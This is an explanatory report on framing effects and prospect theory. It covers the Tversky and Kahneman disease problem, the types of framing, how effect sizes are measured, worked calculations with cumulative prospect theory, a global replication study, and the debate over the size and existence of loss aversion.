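# Framing effects and prospect theory as a guide to how wording changes choices and engagement

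## What a framing effect is

A framing effect occurs when people choose or judge differently because the description of something has changed, even though the facts have not. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of every 100 die, and each description is a frame. Psychologists have studied framing effects since the early 1980s, and economists, political scientists and marketers have since studied them too. The leading explanation is still prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

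Most accounts of framing effects start with a question about an epidemic, which this report calls the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, taking the stated consequences as exact. One group of 152 students read about lives saved (the gain frame), and another group of 155 read about deaths (the loss frame).

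| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved; 2/3 probability that nobody will be saved | 1/3 probability that nobody will die; 2/3 probability that 600 people will die |
| Share choosing the sure option | 72% | 22% |
| Share choosing the gamble | 28% | 78% |

The two columns describe the same programmes. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance that everyone lives is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The sure option and the gamble also have the same expected number of survivors, since 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200. Yet most students chose the sure option under one description, and most chose the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

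Each student read only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The evidence for a framing effect comes from comparing the groups. If the groups were alike, 72% of such people would take the sure option in the gain frame and only 22% would take it in the loss frame, so at least half of them would choose differently depending on which version they read.

### Why expected utility cannot absorb the switch

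Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is to the person choosing. A gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and a rational person takes the option that is worth most. Suppose u(n) is the utility of n survivors out of 600. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(600) = 1. The sure option is then worth u(200), and the gamble is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3.

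A person's choice depends on whether their u(200) is above or below 1/3, and the theory allows either. Someone who thinks rescuing 200 people is half as good as rescuing all 600 has u(200) = 0.5 and takes the sure option. Someone who thinks 400 certain deaths spoil most of the achievement might have u(200) = 0.2 and gamble. Kühberger (2023) notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that a majority for the sure option is therefore consistent with the theory, even though the expected number of survivors is equal.

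The majority choices in the two frames conflict. "400 people will die" describes the outcome with 200 survivors, so its utility is also u(200). Preferring the sure option in the gain frame requires u(200) to be above 1/3, and preferring the gamble in the loss frame requires it to be below 1/3. No utility function can meet both conditions. A person with u(200) at exactly 1/3 could pick either option without contradiction, and the questionnaire had no answer for indifference, but indifference alone does not explain why the picks lean in opposite directions in the two frames. Prospect theory avoids the conflict because it values gains and losses from a reference point, so the same 200 survivors can have two different values.

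A framing effect violates the principle of description invariance. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, by Tversky and Kahneman, defines this principle as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference," and lists it with three other assumptions behind expected utility. Under dominance, a person should take an option that is better in one state of the world and no worse in any other. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under cancellation, a person should ignore any state in which the options give the same result. Theorists had already given up cancellation, and some had also given up transitivity, to accommodate experimental results that contradicted them. Invariance seemed so obvious that most models assumed it without stating it, though whether it should be treated as obvious is disputed.

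The same article has a medical example, from a 1982 study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, in which respondents compared surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some were told that of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and the postoperative period, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others saw the same statistics expressed as deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame, which presents its advantage as no deaths during treatment. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the framing than clinic patients.

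Unlike the previous two cases, another problem in the 1981 article has a clearly wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions to make together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% chose the opposite pair. The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When a separate group of 86 saw these totals, all of them chose the better pair. In a version with small real stakes, 60% still chose the worse pair and 6% chose the better one.

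### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) helped distinguish two ways researchers use the word "framing". Equivalency framing uses logically equivalent descriptions, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations. For example, Druckman cites evidence that people tend to support more government spending on the poor when it is described as giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when it is described as raising taxes. Both descriptions can be true, but neither follows from the other, so emphasis framing does not violate description invariance because people who respond differently to the two are responding to different reasons.

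The distinction between equivalency and emphasis framing matters because most framing research in some fields concerns emphasis. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, cites a review of political communication experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Two headlines for the same news story usually differ in content as well as wording, so a difference in clicks between them doesn't test invariance. But Brugman counts a change of unit as equivalency framing, such as when a politician gives a figure per day instead of per year.

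It is sometimes unclear whether two wordings are equivalent. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would probably agree that the two verbs mean the same thing, but this can't be proved by subtraction, as it can for 200 saved and 400 dead out of 600 people. Even strictly equivalent wordings may suggest different opinions held by the speaker. This possibility is central to the argument over whether framing effects are irrational.

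### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

By the late 1990s, researchers had published many conflicting results on whether positive or negative wording had more influence. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that the results conflicted because researchers had used the same name for different manipulations, and they sorted the experiments into three kinds.

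Risky-choice framing, the kind in the disease problem, presents a sure option and a gamble, either both as gains or both as losses. Researchers measure how willing people are to take the risk. Attribute framing describes one property of a single thing in positive or negative terms, with no gamble or second option. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth found that consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". Goal framing urges an action by stating either the benefit of doing it or the drawback of not doing it. Druckman's example is a 1987 experiment by Meyerowitz and Chaiken on breast self-examination. Women who read that skipping the examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour were more likely to examine themselves than women who read that doing it raises the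 chance.

A result for one kind of framing effect is poor evidence for another, because "works" means something different for each. The loss frame made most students gamble, but negative wording on a packet of mince makes the product less attractive. In a health leaflet, negative wording may make the recommended action more attractive, or it may do nothing. Kühberger's review of the meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) found very small and mostly insignificant effects for goal framing. The psychology may well differ too. Most researchers favour explaining attribute framing by association, where "lean" calls up good thoughts and "fat" bad ones, and attitudes to risk play no role.

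There is also direct evidence that the three kinds of framing are distinct. In *A New Look at Framing Effects*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave 102 people all three kinds of task, in both frames, over two sessions a week apart. Risky-choice and attribute framing had reliable effects, but goal framing did not. People who were more susceptible to one kind were not significantly more susceptible to another. With 102 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 would not reach significance, so the study is evidence against a strong link but does not rule out a weak one. In *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, Thibodeau and Flusberg likewise found no relationship between responses to a risky-choice problem and responses to a change of metaphor, in samples from the United States and India.

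### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest measure is the percentage-point difference. In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 22% chose it in the loss frame, a difference of 50 points. With samples of that size, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980), an earlier report, used slightly different instructions and found a difference of 63 points. In that version, 76% chose the sure option in the gain frame, while 87% chose the gamble in the loss frame, leaving 13% who chose the sure option.

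The size of a framing effect also depends on the study's design. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) report in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* that most studies show each person a single frame. Effects are often smaller when the same person sees both, perhaps because people who notice that the two versions match repeat their answer. In their own experiment, 43 students made hundreds of rapid choices in both frames and gambled in 60.1% of the loss trials and 39.9% of the gain trials. The time pressure and varying probabilities make this 20-point difference only loosely comparable with the 1981 result.

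Researchers use the effect size d to compare framing effects on choices, measured in percentage points, with effects on ratings, such as those on a seven-point scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. To calculate d for a choice, researchers can code the gamble as 1 and the sure option as 0. If 36% gamble in one frame and 64% in the other, the averages differ by 0.28, the standard deviation within each group is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48, and d is 0.58. A d of 0.60 therefore corresponds to roughly 36% against 64%. A common alternative method, which assumes that a normally distributed preference underlies each choice, gives 38% against 62%. By the first method, the 1981 result has a d of about 1.2.

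A change in a rare behaviour can look large or tiny depending on the measure. If a new headline raises the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, from 2.0% to 2.2%, the publisher gains 10% more clicks. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, and the standardised effect size, d, is about 0.014.

Publication bias also distorts an average over published studies, because journals print significant results more readily than null ones. If the true effect is d = 0.20 and each experiment has 50 people per group, an estimate must be about 0.40 or higher to be significant, and chance variation produces one that high in about one experiment in six. If journals printed only those experiments, the published average would be about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect, even if every experimenter were honest.

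Finally, framing experiments differ in where they take place. In a laboratory experiment, people typically answer a questionnaire. The researcher controls every word, participants read the text because that is their task, and their answers usually have no consequences. A field experiment randomizes people in their ordinary setting and records real behaviour, such as whether a household cuts its electricity use. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, stress that an experimenter's materials may not resemble what people meet in daily life, so a lapse in the laboratory is not proof of a lapse outside it.

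It is also unsafe to assume that an effect will be the same size in another setting. A field experiment normally averages the effect over everyone who received a message, including those who never looked at it. If one recipient in five reads the framed sentence, and the frame shifts those readers' choices by 50 percentage points, the measured effect is 10 percentage points.

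## How prospect theory turns wording into a prediction

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) divided a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, a person mentally simplifies the options and sorts their outcomes into gains and losses. In the evaluation phase, the person values each edited option and chooses the one with the highest total. Wording affects the choice during editing, by changing the numbers used in the evaluation.

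### Editing and the reference point

The most important editing operation is coding, which means measuring each outcome from a reference point. For money, the reference point is usually what a person owns now, but the wording of the options and the person's expectations can move it.

Kahneman and Tversky showed this with a money problem. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving a bonus of 1,000 and then choosing between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. Most (84%) took the sure gain. Another 68 people imagined a bonus of 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most of them (69%) gambled. Both groups faced the same final positions, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so they would have chosen alike if they had cared only about final wealth. Apparently they ignored the bonus, which was the same whichever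 option they took, and considered only the gain or loss that followed.

Dropping a shared component is called cancellation. People may also merge identical outcomes, so that two separate 25% chances of winning 200 become one 50% chance. They may round a 49% chance of 101 to an even chance of 100, set aside any amount they are certain to get, and reject an option that is plainly worse. The order of these operations can change the result. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this complication by using only problems where they thought the edited version was clear.

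Cancellation can produce a framing effect even when the reference point doesn't change. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 option. Another group considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would get if they reached the second stage, either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The overall chances were again 25% and 20%, yet 74% chose the $30. In a third group, which chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 with no first stage, a similar 78% chose the $30. People in the two-stage game seem to have cancelled the first stage, which made the $30 look certain.

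### Values and weights

After editing, the value function v converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. The function flattens away from the reference point, so the difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 feels larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same holds for losses. In a 1979 problem that illustrates this, 82% of 68 people preferred a 25% chance of 4,000 plus a separate 25% chance of 2,000 to a single 25% chance of 6,000, as if 6,000 were worth less than its two parts. When the gains were changed to losses, 70% of another 64 people preferred the 25% chance of losing 6,000. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

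The weighting function w converts each stated probability into a decision weight, which is distinct from the person's belief about how likely the outcome is. Someone who accepts that a coin is fair may still give a 50% chance of winning less than half the weight of a certain win. People generally give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. In the 1979 article, 72% of 72 people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, and 83% of another 72 preferred losing 5 for sure to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Overweighting rare events can therefore explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

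For an option that gives x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the total value is:

V = w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y)

A slightly different rule applies when an option guarantees some minimum gain or loss. The 1979 article described the general shape of v and w but gave no formulas for them. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied these:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

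w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ) for gains, with δ in place of γ for losses

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters by asking 25 graduate students to compare 56 money gambles with a range of sure amounts. Each student received $25 regardless of their answers. The median exponents α and β were both 0.88, where 1 would mean no flattening of the value curve. The median λ was 2.25, which makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, although later estimates of λ vary. The weighting parameters were 0.61 for gains (γ) and 0.69 for losses (δ), where 1 would mean people use probabilities as stated. On the gain curve, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91.

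### What the cumulative version changed

The 1992 theory is called cumulative prospect theory because it applies w to cumulative probabilities instead of to each outcome separately. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Losses work the same way, counting from the worst outcome.

The change repairs a flaw in the original rule. Suppose a lottery has fifty different prizes, all slightly under $10, each with a 1% chance, and pays nothing half the time. If each prize gets its own weight of 0.055, the weights add up to about 2.8, and the lottery is valued above $10 in cash even though it can never pay that much. To avoid this result, Kahneman and Tversky had to assume in 1979 that people spot and reject such options during editing. Under the cumulative rule, the fifty prizes share a weight of w(0.5), or 0.42, so the problem does not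 arise. The 1992 version also covers options with any number of outcomes and events without stated probabilities.

None of this affects how the theory handles the disease problem. Each gamble in that problem has only one outcome that differs from the reference point, and that outcome has weight w(p) in both versions. The only relevant change is that gains and losses can have different weighting curves.

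### The disease problem in numbers

"200 people will be saved" encourages readers to take all 600 people dying as the reference point, so survivors count as gains. "400 people will die" encourages them to take nobody dying as the reference point, so deaths count as losses. The 1992 parameters come from choices about money, so using them for lives is an assumption, though Kahneman and Tversky expected the main properties of the value function to carry over.

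In the gain frame, the sure option is worth 200^0.88, or 105.9. Saving all 600 is worth 600^0.88, or 278.5, and a probability of 1/3 has a weight of 0.336, so the gamble is worth 93.6. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people will choose the sure option.

In the loss frame, 400 certain deaths have a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, or −438.5. Losing all 600 has a value of −626.6, and a probability of 2/3 has a weight of 0.564, so the gamble has a value of −353.1. This is less negative than −438.5, so the theory predicts that people will choose the gamble.

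With these parameters, the weight of a 1/3 chance is almost exactly 1/3, so the preference for the sure option in the gain frame comes entirely from the flattening of the value function, which makes saving 600 people worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200. In the loss frame, flattening alone would favour the gamble by about 21 units (−417.7 against −438.5), and the low weight on the 2/3 chance that all 600 die widens the gap to about 85. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman credited both the value function and the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities for the result in both frames, but on their later estimates the weighting contributes only in the loss frame.

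The outcome in which nobody is saved adds nothing to the sum because v(0) = 0. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that, according to prospect theory, deleting the words "2/3 probability that no people will be saved" should therefore leave the framing effect unchanged. This prediction is useful because rival theories make different predictions.

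### Why loss aversion drops out

People often credit loss aversion with the disease-problem result. Kühberger, for example, defines loss aversion partly as a tendency to make riskier decisions when facing losses. In the formulas, however, λ multiplies both options in the loss frame:

- sure option: −λ × 194.9
- gamble: −λ × 157.0

In the loss frame, the gamble is better for any positive λ, and in the gain frame λ does not appear. A person with λ = 1, who feels a loss no more strongly than an equal gain, would therefore switch between frames just like someone with λ = 2.25. So the disease problem is not evidence for loss aversion.

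Loss aversion matters when a choice sets gains against losses. The students in the 1992 experiment typically accepted a coin toss that might lose them $100 only if they could win about $202. Loss aversion can also matter without a gamble. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman repeated an example from the economist Richard Thaler about shops that charge more for paying by credit card. Representatives of the card industry wanted shops to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. A surcharge is a loss relative to the cash price, while a missed discount is only a forgone gain, so customers should mind the surcharge more.

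### When the chances are extreme

The theory also implies that the framing effect depends on the probabilities. If the gamble has a 1% chance of saving all 600 people, the sure option must save 6 to keep the expected number of survivors equal. If the gamble has a 99% chance, the sure option must save 594.

| Chance that all 600 survive | Frame | Value of sure option | Value of gamble | Predicted choice |
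|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Gain | 105.9 | 93.6 | Sure option |
| 1/3 | Loss | −438.5 | −353.1 | Gamble |
| 1% | Gain | 4.8 | 15.4 | Gamble |
| 1% | Loss | −621.0 | −592.1 | Gamble |
| 99% | Gain | 276.0 | 253.8 | Sure option |
| 99% | Loss | −10.9 | −24.9 | Sure option |

When the chance of saving everyone is 1%, people overweight it about fivefold in the gain frame and underweight the 99% chance that everyone dies in the loss frame. Both distortions favor the gamble, but at 99% they reverse and favor the sure option. With the 1992 parameters, the predicted choice changes between frames only when the chance of saving everyone is between roughly one quarter and three quarters. The original problem used a chance of one third, near the low end of that range.

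These predictions follow from what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Their 25 students mostly took risks for unlikely gains and avoided them for likely gains. With losses, they did the opposite. The median student treated a 5% chance of winning $100 as worth $14 and a 95% chance as worth $78. The same student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to a sure loss of $84. The whole pattern held for 22 of the 25 students.

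For equivalent frames, prospect theory implies that the framing effect disappears at extreme probabilities. Kühberger instead takes the fourfold pattern to mean that the effect should reverse at low probabilities, with people gambling for gains and playing safe with losses, but experiments have not found such a reversal. It would require a small chance of gain in one frame and a small chance of loss in the other. Equivalent descriptions of the disease problem cannot provide both, because a 1% chance that everyone is saved is a 99% chance that everyone dies.

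This conclusion needs some caution because Tversky and Kahneman reported that their weighting formula fit reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes 1% and 99%. The 1979 article also allows people to ignore very unlikely events. If readers round a 1% chance to zero, the gamble in the gain frame saves nobody and the sure option saves 6. In the loss frame, the gamble kills 600 and the sure option kills 594. People would then choose the sure option in both frames and, by the same reasoning, the gamble in both at 99%. There is still no framing effect, but every predicted choice in the last four rows of the table is reversed. If people round in only one frame, the framing effect returns. A forecast at extreme probabilities therefore depends on how people edit the probabilities, which the formulas do not cover.

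### Which reference point, and how many people?

The calculation for the disease problem assumed that readers follow the wording, counting survivors as gains in one version and deaths as losses in the other. But they may not. A reader who keeps expecting the 600 deaths in the cover story will understand "400 people will die" as 200 people saved, and take the sure option in both versions. Another reader might start from the present, when all 600 are alive, count every death as a loss, and gamble in both versions. Prospect theory is compatible with all of these readers, but it predicts a framing effect only for those whose reference point changes with the wording.

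Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this gap in 1992, writing that "no formal theory of framing is available". Their 1981 article lists several things that can set a reference point, including the state a person is used to, social norms, and aspirations, realistic or not. These reference points can easily differ. In an example from the 1979 article, someone has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 2,000 or nothing. If they have come to terms with the loss, they see a choice between gains, and the theory predicts that they will play safe. If they have not, the same options in the same words look like a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and the theory predicts that they will gamble.

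Prospect theory is much better at explaining a framing effect than at forecasting one, because it doesn't specify the reference point. After an experiment, researchers can usually find a reference point that fits the results, even if the wording had no effect. To forecast the result of testing two versions of a sentence, a writer has to choose the reference point in advance, based on something other than the theory.

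The theory also has no rule for how many people will deviate from its predictions. Kühberger points out that, read literally, it implies that everyone takes the sure option in the gain frame and everyone gambles in the loss frame. In 1981, 72% took the sure option in the gain frame and 78% gambled in the loss frame. Tversky and Kahneman did not intend the literal reading. They wrote that the properties of v and w are not universal, and for another pair of problems in the same article they claimed only that groups would shift in the predicted direction. But that weaker claim is consistent with a shift of 5 percentage points or 50.

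Predicting a percentage from the theory requires an added assumption. A researcher could let the parameters differ from person to person, or assume that people make mistakes, but fewer when one option is much better than the other. Under the second assumption, loss aversion becomes relevant again. It cannot change which option is better in the loss frame, but it widens the gap in value between them. With the 1992 parameters, the gap is 85 units in the loss frame and 12 in the gain frame. If the rate of mistakes depended only on the size of the gap, the majority for the gamble in the loss frame should have been far larger than the majority for the sure option in the gain frame, but the two were similar.

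### Wordings without a gamble

Much of the wording that people want to test doesn't involve a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Attribute framing is the clearest case. In the ground-beef example, the percentage is a property of the meat, not the probability of an outcome, and Kühberger concludes that prospect theory cannot predict the effect. Counting leanness as a gain from zero and fat as a loss from zero would give the right direction, but that prediction would depend entirely on the choice of reference points, and the simpler explanation by association makes the same prediction.

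Prospect theory applies even less directly to clicks. A reader deciding whether to open an article rarely has a list of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. To apply the theory, someone would have to decide what the reader stands to gain or lose by clicking, what happens if they don't, and where the reference point is. The formulas also leave out attention and curiosity, either of which could easily matter more than how the reader values the outcome. Even if a headline about losses does get more clicks, that result does not follow from the calculation for the disease problem.

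### From loss aversion to "loss messages persuade more"

Goal framing usually involves no stated gamble either, but researchers have often explained it by analogy with prospect theory. Kühberger says the classic explanation, from Rothman and Salovey (1997), is based on loss aversion. If losses weigh more than gains, the argument goes, then telling people what they will lose by not acting should move them more than telling them what they will gain by acting.

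Suppose a repair costs $60 and will save its owner $100. The gain message is "make the repair and you will save $100", and the loss message is "if you don't make the repair, you will lose $100". With the 1992 parameters, an owner who reads the gain message weighs a gain worth 57.5 against a cost worth −82.6, and leaves the repair undone. For an owner who reads the loss message, the repair is still worth −82.6, but doing nothing is now worth −129.5, so the repair is the better option. The gain message works only if the benefit is more than about 2.5 times the cost, while the loss message works whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The choice of message should therefore matter only to people whose benefit is between 1 and about 2.5 times the cost. The number of such people varies from one campaign to another, so a campaigner could not predict the size of the effect even from a firm estimate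 of λ.

The argument also needs assumptions that the theory does not supply. The owner has to take the reference point from the message, which in the loss version means feeling that they already have $100 that they have never received. They also have to weigh the cost and the benefit separately, because an owner who subtracts one from the other sees a $40 advantage in making the repair and does it after either message. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that people usually value a gamble separately from its price, but their 1981 article describes a car buyer who sees neither the price as a loss nor the car as a gift. Finally, readers have to believe both messages equally and give them equal attention. λ measures how heavily an outcome weighs in a choice, and a warning that people distrust or avoid reading may have little effect even if λ is large.

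This argument depends entirely on λ, which cancels out in the disease problem. The gamble's popularity in that problem is therefore no reason to expect a warning about losses to persuade people.

Health psychologists have also borrowed the theory's account of risk-taking. They reasoned that because loss frames encourage people to take risks, loss messages should suit "risky" behaviour such as cancer screening, and gain messages should suit safe behaviour such as using sunscreen. But this changes the meaning of risk. In prospect theory, an option is risky if its outcomes are uncertain, whether they are good or bad. Screening is risky in the sense that it may bring bad news, but people who skip it remain uncertain about their health, perhaps more so than after a test, so it is not obvious that skipping it is the safe option in prospect theory's sense.

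## How prospect theory's own assumptions have fared in tests

For their 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky asked people about imaginary sums of money, and only 64 to 141 people answered each question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of those questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They scaled the amounts to local household incomes and asked everyone all 17 questions in random order.

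### What the global replication tested

Most of the questions are choices between gambles. One offers an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000. Another offers a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility a person who takes the sure 3,000 should also take the 25% chance. In 1979 most people took the sure 3,000 in the first question but the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. In a third question, which changes the first question's gains to losses, most people chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000.

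Ruggeri and colleagues counted a result as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in 1979. When they pooled all countries, 94% of the questions replicated. Kahneman and Tversky had built their argument on 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of those replicated too. However, 77% of the effects measured for each question in each country were smaller than the originals.

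The contrast that failed compares a choice between a 20% chance of gaining 4,000 and a 25% chance of gaining 3,000 with the same choice framed as losses. In 1979, 65% of participants preferred the 4,000 gamble for gains and 42% preferred it for losses. In the replication, about 51% preferred it in both cases. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people who are indifferent between two gains have no preference to reverse when the gains become losses. That is plausible, but the other two contrasts that failed in some countries also concerned reversals between gains and losses. One of them, the lottery-ticket and insurance pair, held in only 12 of the 19 countries. The reversal between a sure amount and an 80% chance, which is the contrast most like the disease problem, held in all 19.

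Because every participant answered every question, Ruggeri and colleagues could also compare each person's answers. Prospect theory was compatible with 91% of the answer pairs, but it allows most possible answers. In the first comparison above, two of the four possible answer patterns fit expected utility, and some version of prospect theory allows those too. A third pattern fits only prospect theory, so random answers would be compatible with it 75% of the time. A more informative result is that 47% of pairs fit only prospect theory and 9% fit neither theory.

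Eleven of the 13 contrasts compare gambles that differ, so they don't test wording. The other two, the problem with bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000 and a two-stage game like the one in the 1981 article, describe the same final prospects in two ways. Both held in every country, which is good evidence that people code outcomes as gains and losses and ignore shared components. But both alter the story around a choice, which is a bigger change than replacing "75% lean" with "25% fat".

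The replication also provides little evidence about loss aversion, because no question combined a possible gain and a possible loss in the same gamble. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's press release, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, defines loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones, but that is risk aversion. Ruggeri and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their study does not answer every criticism of loss aversion.

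### The dispute over loss aversion

The 1979 experiments did not test loss aversion either. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam pointed out in 2019 that Kahneman and Tversky had argued strongly for loss aversion before reporting any experiments to support it (quoted in Collins, *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*).

The best-known evidence for loss aversion came later, from an experiment at Cornell University in which students who had just received a mug wanted roughly twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. People also refuse many favourable bets. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), even an equal chance of winning $20 or losing $15 often feels unattractive.

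Both findings could come from a dislike of change rather than from giving losses extra weight, because keeping a mug and refusing a bet are both ways of doing nothing. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) finds the evidence from risky bets somewhat better than the evidence from mugs, but concludes that it shows an effect that depends on the status quo and on whether the stakes are material. David Gal and Derek Rucker, two marketing researchers, argued in 2018 that loss aversion cannot serve as a general law because losses outweigh gains in some circumstances and not in others.

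In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart seemed to show that experimenters could make loss aversion appear or disappear by changing the range of amounts in a set of 50–50 bets. People looked loss averse when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but not when the two ranges matched. Walasek and Stewart proposed that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. A $15 loss would then seem larger than a $15 gain, because it is near the top of a range that ends at $20, while the gain is in the lower half of a range that ends at $40.

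André and de Langhe (2021) objected that the groups had faced different bets. No fitted model is exactly right, so estimates of λ from different bets can differ even if people's attitudes to losses are the same. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart conceded that λ did not differ between the groups on the bets that every group saw, though they still defend the ranking explanation. This is a serious concession, because if the surrounding amounts had changed how people felt about losses, their choices on the shared bets should have changed too.

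The evidence that loss aversion fades at small stakes is stronger. Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion in 2020 with studies that appeared to find it even for small losses. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated those tasks and got the same result. They then made the gains and losses equal in size, presented them in random order and removed the influence of the status quo. In five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

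### How large is λ?

Researchers still often use the 1992 estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, although much broader evidence is now available. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average at 1.955, with a 95% probability that it lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Two earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) studied consumers' brand choices, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) refitted one model to the raw data from published experiments on gambles.

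These differences matter for the argument that loss messages persuade more. In the example of the $60 repair, a lower λ narrows the range of benefits for which only the loss message works:

| Evidence | Average λ | Only the loss message works if the benefit is |
|---|---|---|
| 25 students (1992) | 2.25 (median) | 1 to 2.5 times the cost |
| 109 estimates, brand choice (2014) | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model | 1 to 1.6 or 1.9 times the cost |
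| 19 estimates, gambles (2018) | 1.31 | 1 to 1.4 times the cost |
| 607 estimates, many fields (2024) | 1.955 | 1 to 2.1 times the cost |

It is hard to say which average is best. Refitting the raw data prevents researchers from choosing whichever model gives the most striking λ, but only 19 estimates were available for refitting. Brown and colleagues included far more estimates, but had to accept each study's own methods.

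The narrow interval around 1.955 measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of the estimates, so it is also of little use for predicting the result in a new setting. In their 2021 working paper, Brown and colleagues reported a median of 1.69, with 93.9% of estimates above 1 and a long tail of high values. Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimate, so a forecaster cannot easily tell whether a new case will fall at the high or low end.

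Most of those estimates also summarise whole groups, and individuals vary more. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,524 people and classified about a quarter as gain-seeking, meaning that they gave gains more weight than equal losses (a λ below 1). They cite work by Chapman and colleagues that found 22% were gain-seeking across earlier laboratory studies and up to 59% in the general population. The predicted effect of the messages reverses for gain-seekers. With a λ of 0.8, the formulas predict that the owner will make the repair after the gain message even if it saves only 78% of its cost, but after the loss message only if it saves at least its full cost.

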